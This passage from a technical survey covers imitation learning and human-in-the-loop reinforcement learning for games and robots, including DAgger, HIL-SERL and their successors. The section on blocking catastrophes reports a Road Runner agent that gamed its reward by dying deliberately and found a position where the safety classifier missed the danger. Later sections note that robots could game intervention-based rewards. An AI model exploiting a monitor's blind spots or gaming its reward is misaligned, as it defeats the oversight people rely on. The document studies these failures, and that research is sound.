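Take a drive of 100 steps in which every step off the road costs 1. In the situations that the demonstrations cover, the policy makes a mistake 1 percent of the time. In the worst case it never gets back on the road, so a first mistake at step 1 costs 100, a first mistake at step 2 costs 99, and so on. The chance that the first mistake falls on any given step is at most 1 percent, so the expected cost is at most

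$$0.01 \times (100 + 99 + \dots + 1) = 50.5$$

With $T$ steps and an error rate of $\epsilon$, the sum is $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, which grows roughly with the square of $T$. A longer drive gives the policy more chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil more later steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard, slightly looser bound:

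$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ is the cloned policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. In the example, $T^2\epsilon$ is 100, which is also the maximum total cost over 100 steps, so the bound provides no useful guarantee.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect the expert's actions in the situations that the learner gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), works like this:

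1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a policy trains on the demonstrations.
2. The policy attempts the task while the system records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The system adds these corrections to all the earlier data.
5. A new policy trains on everything, and the loop returns to step 2.

At the end, the designer keeps the policy that does best in testing. The expert can control some of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

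DAgger's bound replaces one factor of $T$ with the cost of a single mistake:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon + \text{a constant}$$

The error rate $\epsilon$ is now measured in the situations that the learner's own policies reach. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

The term $uT\epsilon$ comes from handing control from the expert to the learner one step at a time. If the learner controls the first 51 steps of a drive instead of the first 50, and the expert controls the rest, the only difference is who acts at step 51. The change adds cost only if the learner makes a mistake there, which has a chance of about $\epsilon$, and it then adds at most $u$. Over all $T$ steps, the added cost is at most $uT\epsilon$.

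In the example, $T\epsilon$ is 1, so the learner makes about one mistake per drive and has to recover once. If the expert can steer back from the verge at a cost of 2, the main term of the bound is 2 instead of 100. If there is a cliff beside the road, $u$ can be as high as 100, and then DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's.

The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. It is useful only if some policy of the chosen kind can imitate the expert well in all the situations collected, a condition the survey *Physical AI* (2026) stresses.

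Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering for each image, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. More laps of ordinary demonstrations did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after 15.

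In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that started its jumps well before reaching obstacles. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle, a position that never appeared in the demonstrations. DAgger's policies also got stuck there at first, but they learned from the expert's corrections how to get out.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

Labelling the correct steering is hard for a person who doesn't fully control the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by watching how the car responds. If the policy is driving and the person's steering has no effect, they get no such feedback. If control switches at random between the person and the policy, the steering seems to lag, and the person may overcorrect.

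In human-gated DAgger, the policy drives the car until the person thinks it has become unsafe. The person then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the person's actions during these takeovers become new training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. Every method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled actions, then added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning. DAgger's results became unstable in later rounds, when the person controlled fewer of the steps. In the final round, HG-DAgger's policy needed so little correction that the person supplied fewer than 2,000 labels.

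Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. They acknowledge that the test was too short for these differences to be reliable.

Counting labels leaves out most of the human time in HG-DAgger, because the person has to watch the whole drive and react quickly. The takeovers also show when the policy needs help. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks as one policy and recorded how much they disagreed each time the person took over. They used the average disagreement in the last quarter of the takeovers as a danger threshold. The finished policy's collision rate was 12 times as high when it started in situations above this threshold as when it started in situations below it.

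### Letting the learner ask for help

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, give the decision to the learner, so that the person can do something else until the robot asks for help. The robot asks when either of two estimates is too high:

- Novelty is the disagreement among several policies trained on different resamples of the person's actions. It works like query by committee.
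- Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the policy will finish the task from its current position, with later success counting for less. This catches situations that are familiar but difficult, such as lowering a ring over a peg.

The user chooses a budget, such as asking for help at 1 percent of steps. The system then sets each threshold at the level that only 1 percent of past situations exceeded. After taking over, the person keeps control until the policy would act nearly as they do and the estimated risk has fallen below its usual level. This makes takeovers longer but less frequent.

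Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. All the policies started from 30 demonstrations. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier methods in which the robot asks for help when it predicts that its action will differ from the person's. The counts of human input are averages per successful training attempt.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Successes without help, out of 100 |
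|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | None | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 43.6 | 73 |

The cloned policy also received extra demonstrations, containing about as many actions as people supplied to the other methods on average. Most of the methods therefore benefited more from corrections than cloning did from a similar number of demonstrated actions.

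Whether ThriftyDAgger saves human time depends on whether time spent watching the robot is counted. It needed about 40 percent fewer takeovers than HG-DAgger but more than twice as many human actions. If watching is not counted, ThriftyDAgger saves time only when each switch of control takes at least as long as about 38 actions. But someone using HG-DAgger also has to watch the robot's own actions, which were about 97 per attempt.

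A study with ten participants measured this more directly. Each person supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching memory game whenever no robot needed help, except with HG-DAgger, which left no time for the game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session on average, and the person intervened 7.9 times. With HG-DAgger, they completed 5.1 tasks with 10.6 interventions. LazyDAgger's robots also completed 5.1 tasks, and its users found 21 pairs of cards, compared with 33 for ThriftyDAgger's users.

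*Physical AI* notes that the method depends on the accuracy of its two estimates. When Hoque and colleagues removed either one, the success rate on the ring task fell from 73 to 49 percent. A robot that is wrongly confident will not ask for help, and there may be no one watching to notice the mistake.

### When cloning is enough

The quadratic bound was long a main argument for interactive correction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs does not depend on the length of the task at all. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability $1-\delta$ the cloned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

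$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from and $R$ is the most reward that one attempt can earn. For the bound to be independent of length, four conditions have to hold:

- Training minimises the log loss, which is $-\log$ of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action.
- The learner's possible policies include the expert's, a condition called realisability.
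- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, so that longer tasks do not require a larger set of policies.
- The total reward has a fixed limit, as it does when an attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

With a million possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and a reward of 1 for success, the shortfall is at most 0.14 with 95 percent probability, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward, $R$ and the bound both grow linearly with $T$ rather than quadratically.

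The proof replaces the error rate per step with the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in an attempt. The learner and the expert see the same situations until the first departure, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. The learner loses at most $R$, and only if it departs. More demonstrations reduce the chance of a departure, and the upper bound on that chance does not depend on the number of steps in the attempt.

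This is consistent with the earlier bound, which assumed a 1 percent error rate. A policy that rarely departs from the expert even once in a 10,000-step task must have an error rate far below 1 percent. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, enough demonstrations will produce such a policy.

They also proved that no interactive method can improve on cloning across all problems that meet these conditions, even when mistakes are easy to recover from. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make cloning noticeably worse. The learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. But cloning got worse with length when the task was to close brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex expert.

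DAgger's success in Super Tux Kart fits this result. The learner applied a linear formula to a 25-by-19-pixel image, so it probably could not represent a human driver's policy however many laps it was trained on.

Experts who vary their actions are harder to clone. The learner's shortfall then shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. Interaction with the expert doesn't remove this difficulty in general.

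### Paying by the label

Foster and colleagues count whole attempts, and in their version of interactive learning the expert labels every step of each attempt. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels instead. In their algorithm, the learner attempts the task, picks one situation at random from the attempt, asks the expert to label it and updates immediately.

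Let $\mu$ be the most reward that one mistake can lose if the expert then takes over, and let $C$ be the price of an interactive label relative to one demonstrated action. Li and Zhang prove that interaction has the better guarantee when $C$ is much smaller than $R/\mu$. If a 100-step drive can earn a reward of 100 and one mistake loses at most 2, an interactive label is worth buying if it costs well under 50 times as much as a demonstrated action. If only success counts and one mistake can ruin the attempt, $R$ and $\mu$ are equal and the advantage disappears.

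On four simulated robots, the interactive learner matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The expert was a trained neural network, which can label an isolated situation as easily as it can act. Human drivers have trouble labeling isolated situations, so $C$ may be large for people.

Starting with demonstrations and then asking for corrections can work better than doing either alone. Li and Zhang construct an example in which the agent has to walk along a cliff edge. A learner without demonstrations keeps falling off before it can learn much. A learner with only demonstrations can get stuck in a safe resting place that the expert never visits. A learner with enough demonstrations to stay on the cliff can match the expert after asking a few questions about the resting place.

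### When the conditions fail

Interaction helps more when the learner is too simple to copy the expert. Foster and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step task in which the expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but the right second move is simple. A cloned policy has to learn the complicated pattern, while an interactive learner can make a poor first move and ask the expert how to correct it.

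In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) found the same distinction in language models. They used reinforcement learning to improve a model at arithmetic puzzles and mathematics, then trained the original model to imitate the improved one. The two had the same architecture, so the student could represent its teacher. Training on the teacher's written answers was enough for the student to match it, and having the teacher assess the student's own answers added nothing. When the student instead learned from answers by a much more capable model, it fell well short of that model.

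They also prove that cloning can fail in this way even in a one-step task, where errors cannot compound. The teacher may almost never produce the kind of answer the student can learn. In their interactive setting, the teacher reveals the exact probability it would give to the student's answer, which a human teacher could not do.

A simple learner may not need to copy the expert's choices. If an expert alternates between two equally good routes in a complicated pattern, the learner only needs to know that both are good. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, used this idea in an algorithm that queries the expert in situations the learner reaches. They proved that it can match the expert as long as the learner can represent the expert's value function, even if it cannot represent the expert's policy, and that no method using only recorded demonstrations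 can do this efficiently in general. In simulated control tasks, their algorithm beat cloning and DAgger, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

Interaction is also useful when experts make occasional mistakes. If an expert slips at random on 5 percent of steps, only about one 100-step demonstration in 170 contains no slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of demonstrations a learner needs to match what the expert would achieve without slips can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner can query the expert during its own attempts, the number of attempts it needs grows at most with the square of the length. The learner controls the attempt, so a wrong answer from the expert adds one bad label but does not derail the remaining steps. The main proofs assume that the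 learner knows how often the expert slips and in what way, which is unlikely with people.

Robots pose a different problem because their actions are continuous. A policy that chooses between "left" and "right" can match the expert exactly, but one that sets a steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. If the system magnifies errors by 10 percent per step, a 1-millimetre error grows to almost 14 metres in 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when a system can be unstable in this way, no method without interaction can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. For some smooth, stable systems, the same growth affects any learner that produces simple policies.

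*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two alternatives to asking the expert for corrections. The policy can commit to several actions at a time, and the demonstrations can deliberately explore a wider range of situations. Both still use ordinary behavior cloning, so they may save expert time where live correction is impractical.

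### No better than the teacher

Corrections can teach a learner to recover from its own mistakes, but not to recognize when the expert's method is poor. If a driver always takes a long detour, a policy that copies every turn has the lowest possible training loss. Nothing in the data rewards finding a shorter route, and if the policy tries one, the expert will steer it back to the detour.

Li and Zhang name this as a limitation of their method, and the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes it as part of the design of imitation learning, which generally does not aim to outperform the expert. A learner can do better than its teacher actually did by averaging out random mistakes, as in Sriraman and colleagues' setting, but its target is still what the teacher would do without those mistakes.

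Scores and comparisons don't impose this limit, which is why most of Warnell and colleagues' Bowling trainers could produce agents that played better than they did. *Physical AI* suggests learning from rewards as another way to improve when a program can check the outcome. A reward for arriving sooner would favour the shorter route even if no driver had ever taken it.

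## Taking control during reinforcement learning

A person can also take control while an agent is learning from rewards. The agent can then treat the person's actions as experience, compare their results with those of its own attempts, and keep whatever earned more reward, rather than having to copy the person as it does in behaviour cloning and DAgger. Interventions can also stop the agent from doing damage while it explores, and lead it to a reward that it would rarely find by chance.

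### Blocking catastrophic actions

The simplest intervention is a veto. *Trial without Error* (Saunders et al., 2017) tested it on agents learning to play Atari games. For about the first four and a half hours of training, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would have led to a catastrophe. A safe action replaced the blocked one, and the agent received a penalty.

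The system recorded every situation, the action the agent proposed and whether the person blocked it. A classifier called the Blocker learned from these records to predict the person's decisions, and then took over from the person permanently. The researchers adjusted the Blocker to block doubtful actions too, since missing one catastrophe is worse than blocking a few harmless actions.

No event in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the researchers chose one event in each game to treat as one. A person could prevent each of these events at the last moment without being good at the game.

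| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without any oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

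Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain points by dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of level 1, where it scored more than it could on the unfamiliar level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to detect the danger, probably because that position looked unlike its training examples, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

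The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training labels. The retrained Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20, but not to zero. A classifier that is nearly always right may still be unsafe if the agent earns more reward whenever it finds one of the classifier's errors.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the penalty was enough without the blocking. Catastrophes became much rarer but never stopped, even in Pong, where the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win. The agent kept forgetting the penalty, because once it had avoided the bottom of the screen for a while, further training overwrote what it had learned. In one agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30 percent. Agents stopped attempting catastrophic actions only when the researchers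 turned off learning and made the agent always take its preferred action. An agent that is still learning therefore needs the block as well as the penalty.

### How many hours blocking would take

The human time needed to train a Blocker is the product of three numbers:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

Here $t$ is the time a person takes to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

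This was a favourable case because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes all the time. Once it had learned to avoid them, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, the researchers estimated that it would take at least a year if walking off a ledge counted as a catastrophe, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge.

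A more careful agent therefore takes longer to oversee. The researchers suggested using agents that look for catastrophes early in training, or calling the person only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation. A modern image model would probably need fewer than 120 examples, but someone would still have to wait for them to occur.

### HIL-SERL

A block prevents a mistake, but a takeover can also show the agent how to recover from one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used takeovers to train real robot arms. Their system, HIL-SERL, learned tasks such as pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard, fitting a timing belt over pulleys with two arms, and flipping an object in a pan. Training works like this:

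1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of other situations, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart, usually with more than 95 percent accuracy. It then supplies the reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a store called the demonstration buffer.
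3. The robot starts to practise. When it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a 3D mouse for steering the arm, and then hands back control.
4. The system saves the robot's own steps in a second store, the reinforcement learning buffer. It saves the operator's steps in both.
5. The learning program takes half of each training batch from each buffer, updates the policy and regularly sends the new version to the robot.

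Steps 3 to 5 run at the same time until the robot succeeds reliably without help.

Equal sampling keeps the robot's attempts from crowding out the human data. If the demonstration buffer holds 5,000 steps and the other buffer holds 45,000, the program draws each step in the first nine times as often as each step in the second. Early in training, the human steps are among the few that lead to a reward.

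The learning algorithm, RLPD, is off-policy, which means it can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose. Its critic estimates the total reward that will follow each action, and the policy moves towards actions with high estimates, whether the operator or the robot first tried them. This lets the robot improve on its operator. With a discount of 0.99 per step, success after 100 steps is worth 0.37 at the start, and success after 50 steps is worth 0.61, so training favours a faster method if the robot finds one.

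Luo and colleagues report that the operator took over often and for long stretches at first, then less often and more briefly. By the end of training, the robots needed no help. They succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of 12 tasks. Eleven of the tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. The robots also assembled an IKEA shelf in all ten attempts by running three of the policies in sequence.

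Policies trained by imitation succeeded 49.7 percent of the time on average, and only 2 percent of the time on the timing belt. For ten of the tasks, these policies learned through HG-DAgger, copying what people did when they took over. They had as many practice attempts as HIL-SERL and about as many interventions. For the other two tasks, where takeovers were impractical, they learned by plain cloning from 50 or 200 demonstrations. HIL-SERL's robots were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies.

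As with HG-DAgger, the operator has to watch the robot throughout training. This takes up to 2.5 hours for most tasks, and the robot has to learn each new skill from scratch. Luo and colleagues did not vary the scenes much or test the robots in unstructured surroundings, and they are unsure whether the method would work for much longer tasks.

### When corrections were necessary

To find out how much the human input mattered, the team removed parts of it on three tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

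| Human input | Memory card | Car dashboard | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Imitation only | 29 | 41 | 46 |

Without human input, the robots learned nothing. Rewards were too rare, as in the corridor example, and a robot can't make a million attempts to find one.

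Corrections were decisive for the dashboard, which two arms had to grip, lift and line up with several holes at once. The version without them never succeeded, even with 200 demonstrations, about seven to ten times as many as HIL-SERL normally uses. As in DAgger, the corrections presumably supplied examples the demonstrations lacked, such as what to do when a pin has caught on the edge of a hole.

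Object flipping needed no corrections. The motion is so quick that an operator can hardly step in halfway, and the researchers describe interventions in this task as undesirable. Cloning reached 47 percent success with 20 demonstrations and 46 percent with 200, so more demonstrations did not help. Reinforcement learning that started from demonstrations reached 100 percent by practising the motion and using the reward to adjust it.

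The memory card task fell in between. Demonstrations and practice were enough for about half of the attempts, and the rest needed corrections. The dashboard result also shows that reinforcement learning without corrections can do worse than imitation, since it reached 0 percent on that task while HG-DAgger reached 41 percent.

The experiment did not test corrections without demonstrations. When it removed the corrections, it also added demonstrations. The dashboard result is more convincing because the extra demonstrations should have helped, but the 100 percent result for object flipping may depend on having 200 demonstrations.

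### The decision to intervene as a reward

HIL-SERL needs a classifier that recognises success. *RLIF* (2023) avoids this by using the person's decision to take over as the reward signal. The agent receives a negative reward, such as −1, when an intervention begins and 0 otherwise, so to maximise its total reward it has to avoid behaviour that makes people intervene.

The person then only needs to recognise trouble, not be good at getting out of it. Suppose a driving instructor always grabs the wheel at the right moment but then steers clumsily. A policy that copies the instructor learns the clumsy steering. With RLIF, a policy can learn from the timing of the grab that it was too close to the kerb, and find a smoother way to stay clear of it.

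This kind of reward covers only what people object to. If an operator steps in to prevent collisions but lets a robot stand still, the robot can earn the highest possible reward by not moving. Operators therefore also have to take over when the robot is making no progress.

*RLIF* used RLPD, the algorithm on which HIL-SERL is also based, without modification. The paper names two limitations. The algorithm has to learn from a mixture of the policy's data and the person's, which may not be easy. The agent also has to act in the real world while it is still learning, which loses one of the main advantages of learning from recorded demonstrations. A safety driver may reduce the risk, but the paper leaves the safety of this kind of exploration to future work.

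### RECAP

HIL-SERL trains a small network for each task. Many newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe RECAP, a method for improving such a model with practice and corrections. Their company, Physical Intelligence, published it in November 2025. After initial training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and then on demonstrations of the particular task, the method repeats these steps:

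1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and during some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as a very large number of steps.
3. The system calculates each action's advantage, which is how much more progress followed it than the value function predicted.
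4. The model trains on all the data, with an extra line of text that labels each action's advantage as positive or negative. The expert's corrections always get the positive label.

When the robot is deployed, the extra line is always "positive", so the model produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

If the value function predicts $n_t$ remaining steps now and $n_{t+N}$ after another $N$ steps, the advantage is

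$$A = n_t - n_{t+N} - N$$

Suppose a robot folding a shirt has 100 steps left. If it has 80 left after ten more steps, the advantage is 100 − 80 − 10 = 10, so it is ahead of schedule. If it instead has 95 left, perhaps because it dropped a sleeve, the advantage is −5. Each task has its own cut-off for a positive label.

This approach turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning, which is much easier to run on a very large model. It also uses bad attempts, because the model learns to associate them with the negative label.

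The main measure was throughput, the number of tasks completed successfully per hour. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding many kinds of laundry, training on data from the robots' own practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a model already trained on demonstrations of the task. Success rates passed 90 percent on every task except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

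These gains required far more robot time than HIL-SERL's. Learning to assemble cardboard boxes took two rounds of practice, each with 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. If every attempt had used its full ten minutes, one round would have taken 160 robot-hours, 60 of them with an expert on hand. Throughput fell after the first round but was twice its starting level after the second.

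Amin and colleagues think corrections fix large mistakes and help the robot discover things it would not have tried, but are unlikely to improve its speed or the finer points of its behaviour. Taking over interrupts the task, and even experts do not intervene with consistent quality. The robot has to learn the rest from the outcomes of its own attempts. In support of this, throughput on T-shirts and shorts rose by 50 percent over two rounds without any corrections.

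The main experiments do not show how much the corrections helped on the harder tasks, because they include no training run on those tasks with the same number of attempts but no takeovers. Labelling every correction as positive also assumes that experts always correct well, which is hard to reconcile with the team's remark about inconsistent quality.

### Which steps deserve the credit

When an operator rescues a robot from a mistake, the critic can learn to overvalue the mistake. Suppose a robot carrying a plug drifts away from the socket, and an operator takes over and gets the plug in 30 steps later. With a discount of 0.99 per step, that success is worth 0.74 of its full value at the moment of the drift. The critic may therefore rate the drift almost as highly as a good approach. Without repeated rescues, the robot would normally fail from that position and the estimate would drop. Luo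 and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, because they inflate the value estimates and make training unstable.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the value estimates for the steps before a takeover. Its method, PACT, trains a small network on the demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. If estimated progress falls before a takeover, the system marks the steps from that point as suspect. It then compares the critic's value for the operator's action with its value for the action the policy would have taken. If the critic gives the policy's action 0.8 and the operator's 0.6, it has ranked them in the wrong order by a margin of 0.2. The system subtracts up to that margin from the target values of the suspect steps, with the largest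 reductions for the last steps.

On five real-robot tasks, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5 percent, compared with 58.0 percent for HIL-SERL. The operator controlled 32.3 percent of the steps instead of 47.1 percent, and average training time fell from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. If the operator's share of the steps was also their share of the time, they spent about 24 minutes per task controlling the robot instead of 40.

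In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) reward the takeover itself. To study when people intervene, they first had eight participants supervise simulated robots. Participants tended to take over after progress had stalled for a while, not in response to a single bad action. This is a problem for any method that blames the last step before the takeover, since the mistake may have come much earlier.

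Their method adds a bonus to every step that a person controls, which encourages the robot to explore the situations and actions people steered it towards. On its own, the bonus would also raise the value of the steps that led to the takeover, so the robot could learn to get into trouble to make a person take over.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic learns only from the task's reward. The optimistic critic, which trains the policy, adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of all later steps from the task critic. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount of 0.99, a single critic could add almost 0.5 to the value of the step before a takeover, while the two-critic design adds nothing to it. When the researchers merged the critics, success rates fell as the bonus grew.

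On three tasks with a real robot and one operator, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than those of the methods it was compared with, and it needed almost 30 percent less human effort. It also improved a vision-language-action model that controlled two arms. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of 30 attempts, while the best alternative never succeeded. When pouring coffee beans from a test tube, it succeeded in 70 percent of only ten attempts, compared with 30 percent for the alternative.

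*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite error, in which the critic undervalues good human actions. Early in training, the reward has not yet spread back from the end of a long task, so the critic can rate the first steps of a perfect demonstration as worthless. ReF-HIL trains a separate value estimate, mainly on successful human experience, and uses it as a floor. It adds a penalty only when the main critic values a human-like action below that floor.

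This mattered most for threading two cables into their slots, the longest of the five tasks. The full method succeeded in 95 percent of attempts, but in only 46.7 percent without this floor and the related corrections for steps before takeovers. Across all five tasks, ReF-HIL reached 90 percent success within 18 to 63 minutes of training and finished with success rates between 91.7 and 100 percent.

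### How closely to follow the person

Human actions are a useful guide early in training but can limit a robot later. Many methods penalise the policy for differing from them, even when the robot has found something better. ReF-HIL replaces this penalty with a "fence". The system learns which actions are close to those people have taken in similar situations. The policy is free to pursue higher value within that region, and the system pushes it back if it leaves.

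With an imitation penalty added inside the fence, success on the cable task was 45 percent after about 70 minutes, compared with 90 percent without the penalty, though each version was trained only once. The fence can also be too restrictive. Removing it raised success at fitting a gear from 95 to 100 percent and roughly halved the time the task took.

*OHP-RL* treats a takeover as a preference comparison in which the person chose their own action over the one the policy proposed. Training moves the policy towards the chosen action and away from the rejected one. A second network, the gate, sets how strong this effect is in each situation. The effect is strong where the critic values the person's action well above the policy's current one, and weakens as that difference shrinks.

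The gate helped on a task in which the robot had to press a bell from above without knocking it over. The robot succeeded in every attempt with the learned gate, in 76 percent with a constant push of medium strength, and in 34 percent with preferences alone and no task reward.

This approach also tolerates vague corrections better than a rival method that partly imitates the operator. In a sandbag-moving task, its success rate fell from 68 to 52 percent when operators steered the robot to a safe area instead of back on course. The rival method's rate fell from 66 to 30 percent.

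Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, vary the freedom by direction of movement. An operator plugging in a phone charger may always correct its height in the same way but approach from slightly different sides. BEE learns the average correction and its spread for each part of the movement, and limits the policy's deviation from it:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

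Here $a_i$ is the policy's action in dimension $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the predicted human correction, $\sigma_i$ is its spread and $D$ is the number of dimensions. A deviation of 2 millimetres adds 4 to the sum where the spread is 1 millimetre, but only 0.25 where it is 4 millimetres. The policy therefore stays closer to the predicted correction where human corrections are more consistent.

BEE adjusts the output of a vision-language-action model without retraining the model. Its success rate averaged 91.2 percent over three real tasks and one simulated one, compared with 57.5 percent for RLT, an earlier method that also used corrections. Adding reinforcement learning and human help to a good policy can temporarily make it worse. On the charger task, the original model succeeded 90 percent of the time, and RLT reduced this to 58.3 percent. With about three times as much practice, RLT reached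 96.7 percent.

All of these methods still need a person nearby. *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out that existing systems generally leave the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction.

### HIL-SERL in other laboratories

Several of the 2026 papers ran HIL-SERL on their own robots for comparison, and none achieved close to 100 percent success with it across all tasks. The table gives average success rates, with the range over tasks in brackets.

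| Source | Tasks | HIL-SERL | The source's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 12 | 100% (100) | The same |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 58% (10–85) | 82.5% (62.5–95) |
| *OHP-RL* | 3 | 50% (16–98) | 79% (68–100) |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | 5 | 5% (0–17) | 96% (92–100) |

Teegavarapu and colleagues had a similar experience. When four people supervised simulated robots, neither HIL-SERL nor RLIF learned the tasks within the allotted practice.

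Later experiments also gave mixed results on the original paper's central comparison. Luo and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning made much better use of corrections than HG-DAgger did. In the *OHP-RL* experiments, HIL-SERL again did better than HG-DAgger on all three tasks. But Luo, Wang and colleagues found that HG-DAgger did better on all five of their tasks, with success rates of 86.7 percent against 16.7 percent at pushing a T-shaped block into place. HG-DAgger also did better in the simulated tests with four people.

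Training time explains part of the difference. A policy that copies people can improve after the first few corrections, whereas a critic that starts from a rare reward needs time before its estimates are useful. The ReF-HIL experiments lasted roughly an hour or less on most tasks, shorter than most of the original training runs. On one real task, Teegavarapu and colleagues had to give the competing methods extra practice before those methods achieved any meaningful success. But time can't explain everything, because HIL-SERL reached only a 10 percent success rate on the assembly task in the PACT experiments after 143 minutes.

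The operator may matter as much as the algorithm. HIL-SERL's designers knew to make short, specific corrections and to let the robot explore in between. They could also choose the cameras and improve the success classifier for each task. Another team using HIL-SERL as a baseline has to learn all this, and has less reason to work as hard on it as on its own method. Badly tuned baselines made some active learning methods look better than they were, and the same problem could be exaggerating the gains of methods newer than HIL-SERL.

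None of these teams repeated the original set of tasks, so their results do not refute the 100 percent result. They do suggest that achieving it depends on skill and tuning that the published method does not fully convey. In a better test, a team with no method of its own would train HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger and the newer methods on the same robot, with several operators, until each method stopped improving.

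## Passing part of the human's work to models and automatic checks

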